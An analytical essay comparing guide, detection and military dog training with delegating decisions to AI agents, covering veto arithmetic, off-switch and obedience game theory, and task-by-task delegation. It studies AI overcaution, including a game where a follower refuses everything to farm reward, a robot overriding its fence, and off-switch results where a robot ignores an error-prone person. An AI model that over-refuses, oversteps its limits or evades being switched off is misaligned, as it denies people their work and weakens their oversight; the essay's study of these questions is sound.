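# What working-animal training and handler liability teach about delegating judgment to AI agents

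## Working animals, their handlers and AI agents

A working animal is one that people train to do a job. Some jobs need only strength, as when an ox pulls a plow. Others need judgment, and the person relying on the animal often cannot check its decision. A blind woman at a curb cannot see the car that made her dog stop, and a soldier cannot smell the buried mine that his dog has found. Neither can ask their dog for its reasons. People have therefore developed practices for choosing which judgments to hand over, training and testing the animals, stopping them, and settling who pays when they hurt somebody.

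AI agents are software systems that act for people with little supervision. They seem to pose a similar problem, and some AI researchers have used guide dogs as a model for how these systems should behave. How well the model fits depends on what each animal decides and who is responsible for the animal.

A handler is the person who directs a working animal on the job. A guide dog's handler is the blind or partially sighted person it guides, not the sighted instructor who trained it. Police and military handlers are professionals. SWGDOG's *Terminology* (2011), a glossary from a US working group on detection dogs, limits the word to people who have completed a recognized course and maintain their skills through practice and recertification. Most of the animals are dogs, though Kirk's history of mine detection, *In Dogs We Trust?* (2013), also mentions African pouched rats that find landmines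 and a US military project to use bees.

### What each kind of dog decides

When a guide dog and its handler cross a street, the handler decides where to go and when to try, but the dog decides whether it is safe to go at that moment. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a public page from The Seeing Eye, the oldest guide dog school in the United States, explains that the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn on a red light, run the light or otherwise enter the crosswalk. If a car is coming, the dog stays where it is until the way is clear.

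That is close to a veto, the power to block an action without choosing another in its place. The dog cannot decide that the pair should go to the bank instead. It has some discretion beyond the veto, since it picks a path around obstacles on the ground and overhead, but only within a walk the handler has chosen.

A detection dog only gives an alert, the behavior by which it signals that it has found a target odor, and the handler acts on it. SWGDOG defines an alert as a change in the dog's behavior "as interpreted by the handler", and makes the handler responsible for reporting it. Its glossary entry for "decision making" concerns the handler's ability to read the dog and tell other officers whether it alerted. An undated US Army course, *Characteristics Of Working Dogs*, describes the same division of labor, in which the dogs react to a stimulus and the handlers decide what it means.

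A dog's alert therefore carries little information. The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022), the rulebook for US Air Force dogs, forbids training any dog on both drugs and explosives, and SWGDOG calls the combination unacceptable. A plausible reason is that a dog that sits beside a suitcase cannot show which of the two it has smelled, and the handler needs to know whether to open the case or clear the building. People also decide what happens after an alert. When an explosives dog alerts, the Air Force requires the handler to stop the search at once and call for specialists, and forbids using a second dog to check the first.

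People have disagreed for decades about how much to trust such a report. In 1982 the scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had overseen experiments on mine dogs for Britain's Ministry of Defence, said that dogs could never be the mine hunter's best friend. Peter Norbury, who had commanded a mine-dog platoon in 1944 and 1945, replied that the dogs found mines consistently, and cited the fact that he still had his feet. This was weaker evidence than he supposed, since officers who had lost their feet were less likely to write in praise of the dogs. Kirk attributes much of the dispute to the two sides' different ideas of what they were judging. Zuckerman wanted a dog that would perform identically for any handler in any place, like an instrument. Under the wartime manuals, trust depended on a particular dog working with a particular handler, who alone could tell when the dog had stopped working but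 appeared to carry on.

Patrol and military dogs use force, but in principle they decide less than other working animals. Under Department of the Air Force rules, the handler judges whether force is justified, makes sure the dog has identified the right person, and gives the order. On the command "get 'em", the dog must pursue, bite and hold the person until it hears "out". The Army course likewise describes patrol dogs as attacking only on command.

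The Air Force rules call for periodic training in which a dog guarding a suspect attacks again without command, and they require handlers to warn people that a dog may bite "with or without command". The dog must therefore sometimes judge whether a suspect's sudden movement is an attack. One animal may also do two jobs. Veterinary guidance from the American Animal Hospital Association (AAHA) uses the term "dual-purpose" for a protection dog that also searches for drugs or explosives.

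### Where "intelligent disobedience" comes from

Guide dogs are trained in intelligent disobedience, which means refusing a command that would put the handler in danger. A dog may, for example, stay at the curb after hearing "forward." In *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, the historian Pemberton (2019) credits the phrase to The Seeing Eye, a school founded in 1929 by the dog breeder Dorothy Eustis and Morris Frank, a blind salesman. His main evidence is some 3,000 pages of lectures to instructors by the school's head trainer, Jack Humphrey, dating from 1938.

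The school was working against the reputation of its first breed, the German shepherd. Americans knew it as a police dog, and its admirers staged mock attacks to show how the dogs defended their owners. Konrad Most, a renowned German trainer of police and military dogs, used fear to produce unconditional obedience. A dog trained that way would presumably walk a blind person into traffic on command. Humphrey's instructors had to produce a dog that walked ahead of its handler and treated "forward" as a request to grant if it was safe, so he had them speak commands in a warm tone. Pemberton cautions that the lectures idealize what the dogs could do. They are much better evidence of what the school wanted than of how often it succeeded.

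The Seeing Eye still says the principle of intelligent disobedience separates its training from other programs. This is hard to accept today as a claim about other service dog schools, because Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* says service dog trainers generally prize the skill, especially guide dog trainers. The claim is much more plausible as a contrast with detection and military work.

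The closest equivalent in detection work is a dog that stays with an odor while its handler pulls it away. Guthrie (2026), in *Does Your Dog Know What Matters Most in the Search?*, calls this "intelligent disobedience". Guthrie, who trains detection dogs, argues that every dog ranks the signals it receives, including odor, the handler's movements, leash tension and memories of past rewards. Training should teach the dog to rank odor high enough that it stays with the scent when a late or clumsy handler starts to walk off. SWGDOG calls a similar idea "independence", the dog's capability to perform without help or influence from the handler. The American Kennel Club (AKC) reports that one person who wanted to join a detection dog project went further and believed that obedience training was against the rules.

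Trainers reward both Guthrie's dog and the guide dog for resisting the handler, but for different purposes. Guthrie's dog mostly resists cues that the handler never meant to give, which keeps its report accurate. The guide dog protects the handler's life by resisting a command that the handler did mean. Guthrie's usage also comes from one trainer, and the SWGDOG glossary has no entry for "intelligent disobedience". It defines "refusal" as a lack of response or a declining of instruction, with no mention that a refusal might be correct.

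Military sources treat refusal as a fault or a limit. British reports from the Second World War, which Kirk quotes, describe mine dogs that tired and would not work, and trainers who tried to restore the dogs' keenness. The Department of the Air Force lists its dogs' reluctance to cross open grates, see-through floors and other places that look dangerous as one of their limitations. A guide dog instructor would want a dog to show much the same reluctance at the edge of a subway platform.

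Trained refusal of a command is therefore largely limited to guide dogs and other service dogs, though a glossary, one rulebook and a wartime history cannot rule out a police or army program that teaches it. The pattern makes sense because a guide dog's handler cannot see the danger in a command, while a patrol dog's handler can usually see what the dog sees. A detection dog's handler lacks the dog's sense of smell, but the dog can do its whole job by reporting what it smells and leaving the decision to someone else.

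### AI agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step direction. Mirsky (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that the term has no agreed definition. Much of the recent work concerns agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In late 2026 such agents write and test software, analyze data, use websites and run research experiments, alone or in large teams, usually without anyone watching every step. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

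Mirsky argues that AI systems that work alongside people are too obedient, and that designers should make them capable of intelligent disobedience, as guide dogs are. One example is medical software that challenges a doctor's prescription when the dose looks wrong. Mirsky uses a scale of autonomy from 0, a machine that repeats a fixed sequence, to 5, a system that needs no human oversight. A guide dog that refuses to cross the road is acting at level 2, and one that pulls its handler clear of an obstacle is acting at level 3. The example for level 4 is a warehouse robot that breaks through its own fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

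Experience with guide dogs lends little support to that last case. "Disobedience" covers both declining to act and overriding a restriction, and guide dogs mainly decline. A dog that wrongly refuses to cross usually delays its handler only briefly, whereas a robot that wrongly breaks its fence does something nobody authorized, among people who counted on the fence. As Mirsky could point out, the dog also acts unbidden when it swerves around an obstacle, but it does so within limits that its trainers and handler have accepted.

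An AI agent's work involves several parties, as a working dog's does. The developer trains the AI model, the deployer uses it in a product or organization, and the user gives it the task. The agent's actions may also affect third parties. The roles correspond roughly as follows.

| Role | Seeing Eye dog | US Air Force dog | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces and trains it | Breeder, school and instructors | Breeder and the 341st Training Squadron | Developer |
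| Puts it to work | The blind owner, with the school's support | The commander of the unit that owns it | Deployer |
| Directs it on the job | The same blind owner | The assigned handler | User |
| May suffer harm from outside the arrangement | Pedestrians and drivers | Bystanders | Third party |

The Air Force column fits best because three separate parties train, own and work the dog. A guide dog's owner is also its handler, and the school stays involved after the dog goes home. In the 1930s, according to Pemberton, The Seeing Eye asked for monthly reports and retrained the dog or the person if the pair became unsafe. AI roles can merge too. A company that uses its own model to work on its own code is developer, deployer and user at once.

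The analogy is weakest for the handler. A military dog answers to one designated person, and the Department of the Air Force warns that the dog's performance drops markedly if someone else has to take over. The British army of the 1940s treated petting another man's mine dog as a serious offense. An AI agent takes direction from its developer through training, its deployer through standing instructions, and its user through the task. Their wishes can conflict, and sometimes the user is another AI agent. An Air Force handler of any rank must also pass a course before handling a dog and then works beside it, while an AI agent's user may have had no training and may be asleep while the agent works.

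Another mismatch is that a guide dog disobeys to protect the person who gave the command, whereas an AI agent may have to refuse a command to protect someone else, such as when a user asks for help defrauding a third party. Nothing in guide dog training deals with a handler who means harm, so the phrase "intelligent disobedience" fits an agent that saves its user from a mistake much better than one that refuses to help its user harm others.

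Because the roles are this uneven, each practice from animal work needs to be examined separately for what problem it solves, whether an AI agent poses the same problem, and whether the solution depends on something only the animal has. A guide dog's veto at the curb protects a handler who cannot see the car, and a user who has not read the files an agent is about to delete needs similar protection. The third question is harder, because the car would probably hit the dog as well, while an agent that deletes the wrong files loses nothing.

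## Deciding which judgments to delegate

When a guide dog and its handler reach a road, the handler makes most of the decisions. The International Guide Dog Federation's *Standards 2026* (2026), which schools must meet to be accredited by the federation, require the dog to stop as close to the curb as is practical so that the handler can work out what to do. The handler decides when to start and cues the dog, and the pair crosses in a straight line. The standards recommend, but do not require, that the dog indicate the best place to cross. Handlers must show that they know how to make crossing decisions, and they need enough sense of direction to give the dog clear instructions.

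The dog can overrule the handler only to avoid an approaching vehicle. It must stop or refuse to move forward when the vehicle would cross its path or risk hitting the pair, and it must not set off again until the danger has passed, "even if instructed to do so by the handler". The handler can still turn around or choose another crossing, and the dog may not start across on its own, even when the road looks clear.

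The pair thus moves only when both are satisfied. Suppose the handler, by listening, misses one dangerous moment in ten, and the dog, by watching, also misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. The misses are probably fairly unrelated for a quiet electric car, which is hard to hear but easy to see, and less so for a car that comes around a bend at high speed. The benefit depends on the two having different sources of information, so a user and an AI agent who both rely on the same mistaken summary of a file would not get it.

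The principle is to let the animal veto actions when it perceives the danger better than the person does, and to leave the goal, route and timing to the person. This fits other rules in the standards, which have the dog find doorways, stairs and elevators on cue and wait for another cue before leaving an elevator. But the principle isn't enough to decide whether a particular veto is worth having, because an animal that perceives more than its handler still makes mistakes.

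### When a veto pays

A veto prevents some harm and causes some needless stops. Over many commands it pays when

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·C

Here p is the chance that a command is unsafe, d is the share of unsafe commands the dog or machine catches, and f is the share of safe commands it refuses. H is the harm an unsafe command would do, and C is the loss from a needless stop. The left side is the average harm prevented per command, and the right side is the average loss per command from needless stops.

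The following two cases use invented numbers. In both, 1% of commands are unsafe (p = 0.01), and the veto blocks 90% of the unsafe commands (d = 0.9) and 5% of the safe ones (f = 0.05).

| | Crossing a road | Routine office task |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from an unsafe command (H) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cost of a needless stop (C) | 1 | 5 |
| Average harm prevented per command | 9 | 0.18 |
| Average cost of needless stops per command | 0.05 | 0.25 |
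| Does the veto pay? | Yes | No |

Out of 10,000 commands, 100 are unsafe and the veto blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 85% of all refusals are mistakes. A blind person crossing a road should be happy to accept that many mistakes, because each one means only a short wait. An office worker whose software agent refused this often would lose more from the delays than the agent saved. With these error rates, the veto is worthwhile only if obeying an unsafe command does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a needless stop.

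The same arithmetic indicates how readily the dog should refuse commands. A dog that refuses more readily will usually catch more dangers but also stop needlessly more often. At the road, catching one more percentage point of the unsafe commands justifies up to about ten more percentage points of needless refusals. In the office, it justifies only 0.04 of a point. An AI agent with the same level of caution for every job will therefore refuse too often in some jobs and too rarely in others.

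The office veto would prevent more harm than it causes if the agent wrongly refused fewer than about 3.6% of safe commands, or if a needless stop did less harm, perhaps because the agent asked a question and carried on with other work while it waited. The same would be true if the agent used the veto only for riskier commands. If one in twenty commands to delete files is a mistake, a veto over deletions alone prevents 0.9 units of harm per command and causes 0.24.

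Differences in perception mainly affect p, the chance that a command is unsafe. A sighted person rarely steps in front of a car they can see, so a dog that could veto a sighted person's crossings would have few unsafe commands to catch. Even with the harm set at 1,000, the veto would not be worth having if fewer than about one command in 18,000 was unsafe. This helps explain why a patrol dog, whose handler can usually see what it sees, has no comparable veto.

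The inequality leaves out the time and money that checking takes. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) points out that a machine that examined every command would work less efficiently. A dog at the curb already watches the traffic, but an AI agent that rereads every file before acting spends time and money on all commands, even the safe ones. The inequality also treats people's behavior as fixed. A handler who comes to rely on the dog may listen less carefully, which raises p, and a user tired of needless refusals may switch the veto off.

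### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

The inequality assumes that a veto has fixed error rates. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) instead models the handler and the dog as players who each anticipate what the other will do. They play a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The handler leads by proposing an action, and the dog then obeys or disobeys.

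The leader can recognize an action that would reach the goal immediately, but cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones that fall short of the goal. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm. In the version that Hornig and Mirsky wrote for training software, the payoffs at each step are as follows.

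| Leader's proposal | If the follower obeys | If the follower disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | Leader +1, follower 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |
| Harmful | Leader −1, follower −1 | Leader 0, follower +1 |
| Anything else | Both 0 | Leader 0, follower −1 |

In a one-step game, the follower does best by refusing harmful actions and obeying all others. If some action reaches the goal, the leader proposes it and the follower obeys, so the leader gets 1 and the follower gets 0. If no action reaches the goal, the leader gets 0 whatever it proposes, because the follower blocks anything harmful. When the goal is one step away, the follower does not need to use its veto, because the leader already knows which action is safe. A handler at a curb does not know which action is safe, so the guide dog's situation corresponds to the longer games.

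The longer games can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps. A safety trap is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads only to another situation in the set. Inside one, the leader keeps proposing actions and the follower keeps blocking the harmful ones, earning a point for each block. The follower prefers this to reaching the goal, which earns it nothing, so the handler stays safe but never crosses the road.

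Hornig and Mirsky reply that the leader can anticipate this. A leader who sees an action that reaches the goal can keep proposing it, and the follower will give in because it loses a point for each needless refusal. They conclude that the pair reaches the goal in finite time whenever a safe path exists.

That conclusion seems less certain when the goal is more than one step away. Suppose the leader has three harmful actions and one safe step toward the goal, and picks among them at random because it cannot tell them apart. A follower that blocks only the harmful ones earns three points on average before the leader picks the safe step and the pair moves on to the goal. A follower that refuses everything gains a point three times out of four and loses one otherwise, so it averages half a point per turn for as long as the game lasts and is ahead by the seventh turn. The leader might keep track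 of which actions the follower has refused, but it would learn nothing from a follower that refuses them all.

Rewarding the follower for each harm it blocks causes the problem. If a correct refusal earned nothing and harm still carried a one-point penalty, the follower that refused everything would lose a quarter of a point per turn, while the one that refused only harmful actions would lose nothing. A developer who judges a safety feature by the number of dangers it blocks may create the same bad incentive, because the count rises fastest when users never finish their work.

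Two of the game's assumptions also favor the veto. One is that the follower recognizes harm perfectly. This sets d to 1 and f to 0 in the inequality, so having a veto can never do worse than having no veto. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and might obey a harmful command.

The other assumption is that refusing leaves the world unchanged. This is nearly true when a guide dog refuses to leave the curb, but much less so when it stops in the middle of the road. The International Guide Dog Federation requires the dog to stop for a vehicle there too, although standing still in traffic carries its own risk. Hornig and Mirsky note that a guide dog's surroundings change, but they leave changing environments to future work. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave them split between the old system and the new one. A needless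 stop therefore tends to do more harm once work has begun, so the best time for a veto is usually before the first step that is hard to undo.

### When a machine should obey

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the opposite arrangement, in which the machine proposes and the person can veto. A robot wants to benefit a person but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it proceed or switch it off. She knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot knows only how probable each possible value is.

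Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth 10 to a person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 9, because the person will block the action in the bad case. A robot designed to get the best result for the person therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general, provided that the person decides rationally and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that was certain of the action's value would gain nothing by waiting.

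The robot may also have no reason to wait if the person makes mistakes. If she blocks three good actions in ten, waiting is worth only 6.3, and the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't secure obedience by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with too little confidence in its own estimates is of little use. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

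The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, but a handler at the curb does not know everything the dog knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and proves that if one party knows everything the other does, the pair loses nothing by letting that party decide alone. The dog does not know where the handler wants to go. If it did, this result would favor letting it decide everything. Because each knows something the other does not, the best policy may be to divide the decision.

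In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
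| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, she does best by agreeing only when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the code that might crash the computer and runs the code for version 1.0 without asking, because the worst result of running that code is minor. If the assistant told her which code it had, she could make the right choice every time, and the average would be 2.

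This last figure matters for the comparison with dogs. A guide dog needs a veto partly because it cannot tell its handler that a car is coming from the left at 40 miles an hour. An AI agent often can report what it has found, so a warning may replace a veto and leave the decision with the user, if the user has time to read it and good reason to believe it. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or letting the AI say a little more, can backfire by making it best for the AI to defer less. Their proofs assume that asking carries no penalty and that the AI and the person have the same goal.

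Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, considered a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. They proved that always obeying her is the robot's best policy only if she never errs. Otherwise, the robot can do better by inferring her preferences from her past orders and acting on its best estimate, which means sometimes disobeying her.

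The proof assumes that the robot has the right kind of model of the person. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the things she cared about, those robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors erred toward obedience and still did better than the always-obedient robot. One proposed safeguard is a trial period in which the robot follows every order while checking its model. If the model is complete, the robot should nearly always agree with an order that is its only evidence of what she wants. If it would often have disagreed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err toward obedience for now.

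A guide dog's veto mostly avoids the problem of the incomplete model, because the dog has to recognize an oncoming car but doesn't need to know why its handler wants to go to the pharmacy. Hornig and Mirsky's follower likewise needs no reward for reaching the goal. This is a good reason to give an AI agent a veto for a few recognizable dangers rather than a general license to do what the user really wants.

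Some researchers propose machines that would do more than refuse a command. Mirsky describes a guide robot that could safely take the next turn but proposes another route because the requested one leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. *R-HTN* (2026) describes software agents that change the plan when a command would break one of their standing directives, but still try to achieve what the user intended. Either could be more helpful than a refusal, but both require the machine to infer the person's aims. The simulations suggest that a machine with an incomplete model of those aims may do more damage than an obedient one.

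### Delegating task by task

Mirsky's scale of autonomy offers a way to describe how much a machine decides.

| Level | What the machine decides | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Nothing | A factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence |
| 1: Support | What to suggest | A grammar checker whose user approves each change |
| 2: Occasional autonomy | Well-defined parts of a task | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
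| 3: Limited autonomy | Everything under some conditions, including when to hand back control | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| 4: Full autonomy under constraints | Everything within set limits, unless a person overrides it | A warehouse robot inside a fenced site |
| 5: Full autonomy | Everything | A system that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest |

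A guide dog moves between levels 2 and 3 during a single walk and has no say in the destination. The scale therefore describes individual decisions better than whole animals or machines, and a company that asks what level of autonomy its AI agent should have is probably being too broad. Mirsky observes that machines that take control from people are mainly found in navigation, where goals are clear, rules are well defined and sensors are reliable. In surgery, education and mental health, goals are harder to specify and feedback comes late or rarely. She advises starting with fully cooperative settings and clearly defined limits, with human designers keeping ultimate control.

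Another reason to decide task by task is that current AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate from August 1 to October 18, 2026, was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. For all tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate in October was 46%, up from 23% in March. Relying on the 46% alone would lead a manager to trust the agents too little with monitoring and far too much with writing that code.

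Part of that rise may have come from better delegation. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned to agents, so the increase does not measure improvement in the models alone. In interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment, which suggests they would keep those judgments for themselves.

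People cannot easily guess where an agent's weak spots are. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call frontier AI models "jagged" because they perform at an expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. An agent's success at a difficult task is therefore weak evidence that it can do an easier one, and Morris and colleagues argue for measuring each model's strengths and weaknesses.

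Even a separate success rate for each task is not enough to decide what to delegate. A 79% success rate for monitoring does not distinguish missed faults from false alarms, which have very different weights in the veto inequality. The time needed to check the work also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a piece of code would take an engineer three hours to write and 15 minutes to test. An agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time still saves her half an hour on average, because she finds out quickly when it has failed. Now suppose that watching a training run would also take her three hours and that she would catch any fault. An agent doing the monitoring fails 21% of the time, each time by missing a fault that wastes 20 hours of work. Delegating the monitoring saves three hours but loses 4.2 on average, so it is the worse task to delegate despite its much higher success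 rate.

Where checking is practical, a person can delegate most of the work and keep the decision to go ahead. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which the company's model, Claude, diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The engineer kept control of the timing, as a handler does at the curb. How useful that control was depends on what Claude told the engineer about the fix. A person who is asked only for permission is in the same position as the woman who does not know which code she is approving.

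## Training an animal or a model to refuse an unsafe command

Guide dog schools choose cooperative dogs and then teach them to refuse unsafe commands. *Stage 3*, a booklet about training at The Seeing Eye, says the school looks for "biddable" dogs, which enjoy working with people, and that intelligence has little to do with how trainable a dog is. Terriers and hounds tend to be harder to train because people bred them to work independently. Cooperation matters even in a dog that must sometimes disobey, because an independent dog would probably ignore many commands for reasons of its own, and a blind handler could not easily tell whether it had stopped because of danger or because something had distracted it.

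Trainers then befriend the dogs before teaching them any guiding. CNIB's *Inside Scoop*, written with the trainers of a Canadian guide dog program, describes how volunteers raise the puppies from about eight weeks old and professional trainers take over at 12 to 17 months. The trainers spend the first two weeks bonding with the dogs and checking their obedience. Jack Humphrey, The Seeing Eye's head trainer in the 1930s, had his instructors spend the first week playing with the dog, feeding it and getting it used to their touch. According to Pemberton, the school believed that a dog's ability both to obey and to disobey depended on its attachment to its handler.

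### From obedience to refusal

Leader Dogs for the Blind, a school in Michigan, trains its dogs in four phases of about a month each and teaches refusal well into the course.

| Phase | What the dogs practice |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Obedience with a new person, walking on a loose leash, first work in harness and at curbs |
| Basic | Straight lines, turns, obstacles, stopping at curbs and for traffic |
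| Intermediate | Overhead obstacles, stopping when a vehicle pulls into their path, refusing "forward" when there is a hazard |
| Advanced | Busy streets, several moving cars and difficult obstacles in Detroit |

Guide Dogs for the Blind, another US school, follows a similar order. Its *Focus on the Phases* (2023) places the first lessons in intelligent disobedience in the third phase of training, when instructors also check that a dog can do basic guiding without help. The likely reason is that until a dog reliably goes when told to, it may be stopping at random, so neither the dog nor the instructor can learn much when it stops in front of a car.

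Training with moving vehicles comes later, in the fifth phase. An experienced staff member drives a vehicle out in front of the dog on a carefully planned route, and the instructor teaches the dog to stop at a safe distance. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind, the dog may then have to wait, back up or speed ahead, depending on what the driver does, and it gets many repetitions.

Instructors stage near misses because real ones are too rare and too dangerous to rely on for training. In a staged near miss, the instructor also knows what the driver is about to do, and so knows how the dog should respond. The vehicle does not always do the same thing, so the dog has to keep watching it rather than rely on one fixed response.

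The school's definition of intelligent disobedience includes both refusing the command and moving in a different, safer direction. Moving in a safer direction is slightly more than a veto, since a dog that speeds ahead has chosen an action.

### Letting the dog make mistakes

Humphrey's central rule was that an instructor must never prevent a fault he could see coming. If the dog went over a curb without stopping, the instructor had to stumble, as a blind handler would. If it passed too close to a pedestrian, he had to walk into the pedestrian rather than turn his shoulder to avoid the bump. In the lectures Pemberton studied, Humphrey said that only this would make the dog realize "that it is the responsible guide".

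The rule seems to work in two ways. First, it gives the dog's mistakes consequences. When the instructor stumbles at a missed curb, the harness jerks, the walk stops for a moment and the dog gets no praise, so the dog learns that its own decision determined what happened. If the instructor stepped over every missed curb, the dog would learn that someone else was looking out for curbs.

The rule also removes cues that a blind handler can't give. A sighted person tends to slow slightly before a curb, and the dog can feel this through the harness. It may learn to stop when the person slows, which works perfectly in training but fails with a blind handler. Humphrey told instructors to keep their heads still and move only their eyes, because a dog might drift in the direction the head turned. After saying "forward", an instructor had to stay where he was until he felt the dog pull. A dog that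 waited for the man to step first was unsafe, since a blind man would not know when to step. New instructors wore a blindfold 24 hours a day for their first month to learn how a blind handler moves.

The evidence for the rule is Humphrey's experience and his reasoning, which is persuasive about the hints. Pemberton describes no comparison between dogs trained with the rule and dogs trained without it. The rule is also limited by danger, because an instructor can risk stumbling over a curb but can't risk letting a dog lead him in front of a bus. Schools therefore need staged vehicles for the most important lesson.

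The dog had to learn from its mistakes without becoming frightened. Humphrey thought that every correction drove the dog away a little, so he had the instructor follow each one as soon as possible with an exercise the dog could easily do and be praised for. A frightened dog might stop more often, but it would be reacting to the instructor rather than the traffic.

### Bad handling on purpose

CNIB trainers start by giving the dog more help than Humphrey's rule seems to allow. They use their voices, hands and body position to show the dog what to do, and withdraw this help as it takes over more of the decisions. In the last stage they "actively interfere" by following the dog badly, stepping over curbs or pushing the dog off its line of travel. The dog must ignore this and do what it has learned.

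Humphrey's instructors acted like an ordinary blind handler, whereas CNIB's trainers temporarily act like a bad one by giving the dog misleading signals. This is a harder test, because the dog has to keep to its training despite those signals. It is also realistic, since a tired or lost handler will sometimes pull the wrong way. CNIB calls the process delicate and increases the dog's rewards during it to avoid confusing the dog. The dog has spent months learning to follow the person's directions, and a trainer who interfered too early or too harshly might teach it to ignore them all.

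Once the dog goes home, the handler is responsible for correcting its errors. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* tells handlers to stop abruptly at the point of the error, perhaps with a quick "oh, ouch", then reposition the dog, let it try again and praise it when it gets it right. An error the handler lets pass is likely to happen again. After a missed curb, the handler praises the dog at the curb, because that is where it should stop, but after a bump into a post, the handler must not praise the dog beside the post, or it will learn to lead people to posts.

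The lecture covers three common errors: bumping into things, overstepping a curb or stair, and drifting off line. They do not include needless refusals, which would be hard for a blind handler to correct. If the dog misses a curb, she knows at once because she trips. But when it refuses to cross, she may not know whether a car was there, and punishing a correct refusal may teach the dog to walk into traffic. A sighted instructor can see whether the road is clear, so the best time to remove needless refusals is before the dog leaves the school.

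### Does the dog understand danger?

A dog that stops for cars might understand that cars can hurt people, or it might just have learned to stop at certain sights and sounds. These two kinds of dog would behave differently only when they faced a hazard unlike those in their training.

The Seeing Eye teaches guide dogs that they are as wide and tall as their handlers, so the dogs avoid branches they could easily walk under. A dog's fear for its own safety cannot explain this behavior. But the dog could have learned to stop for things at that height without understanding that a branch could hurt the handler.

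The schools' methods suggest that they do not rely on dogs having a general understanding. Guide Dogs for the Blind takes dogs to many kinds of streets because curbs and sidewalks vary and the dogs have to learn to apply their skills to each. CNIB calls this kind of practice imperative. A school could test whether dogs have a general understanding by presenting trained dogs with a hazard unlike any they had met, such as an open cellar hatch, and comparing them with untrained dogs. None of these schools describes such a test.

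For most handlers, it matters little which cues a dog uses to recognize danger, as long as those cues cover the dangers they meet, but it does matter when their surroundings change. A dog that had learned to stop for the sound of an engine would have been safe for most of the last century but would be unsafe around electric cars, and its instructor might never have known that it was relying on sound.

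There seem to be few good measurements of how often guide dogs refuse unsafe commands in real traffic. The most useful evidence here comes from *She's a dog at the end of the day* (Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues, 2017), a telephone interview study of 63 British guide dog owners. When asked for an example of pleasing behavior, owners praised safety in traffic more than anything else. One said she had twice told her dog to go forward on a main road and it refused because a car was signaling a turn. Other owners called their dogs unpredictable in traffic, which they attributed to the dog being scared, distracted or close to home.

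These interviews show that refusals happen and that owners value them, but not how reliable the dogs are, because Craigon and colleagues did not count how many dangerous vehicles each dog met or how many it missed. The sample is probably also biased toward success. The charity that supplied the dogs also supplied the list of owners, and only people with a working dog could take part, which left out anyone who had sent a dog back as unsafe and had no replacement yet. Owners may also be unaware of some mistakes, such as when a dog leads them in front of a car that brakes in time.

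The schools could collect better figures. To show with 95% confidence that its dogs miss fewer than one staged vehicle in a hundred, a school would need about 300 encounters without a miss. That is a lot for one dog but not for a school that trains many dogs a year and already stages the encounters. The school would also have to record how often the dogs stopped when the road was clear, because judging whether a veto does more good than harm requires both the catch rate and the needless-refusal rate.

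### Teaching a model why

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents, then trains on example conversations, and then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards its better responses. Developers can teach refusal at any of these stages. As with the dog, it is hard to know whether the model has learned something general or only the cases it was trained on.

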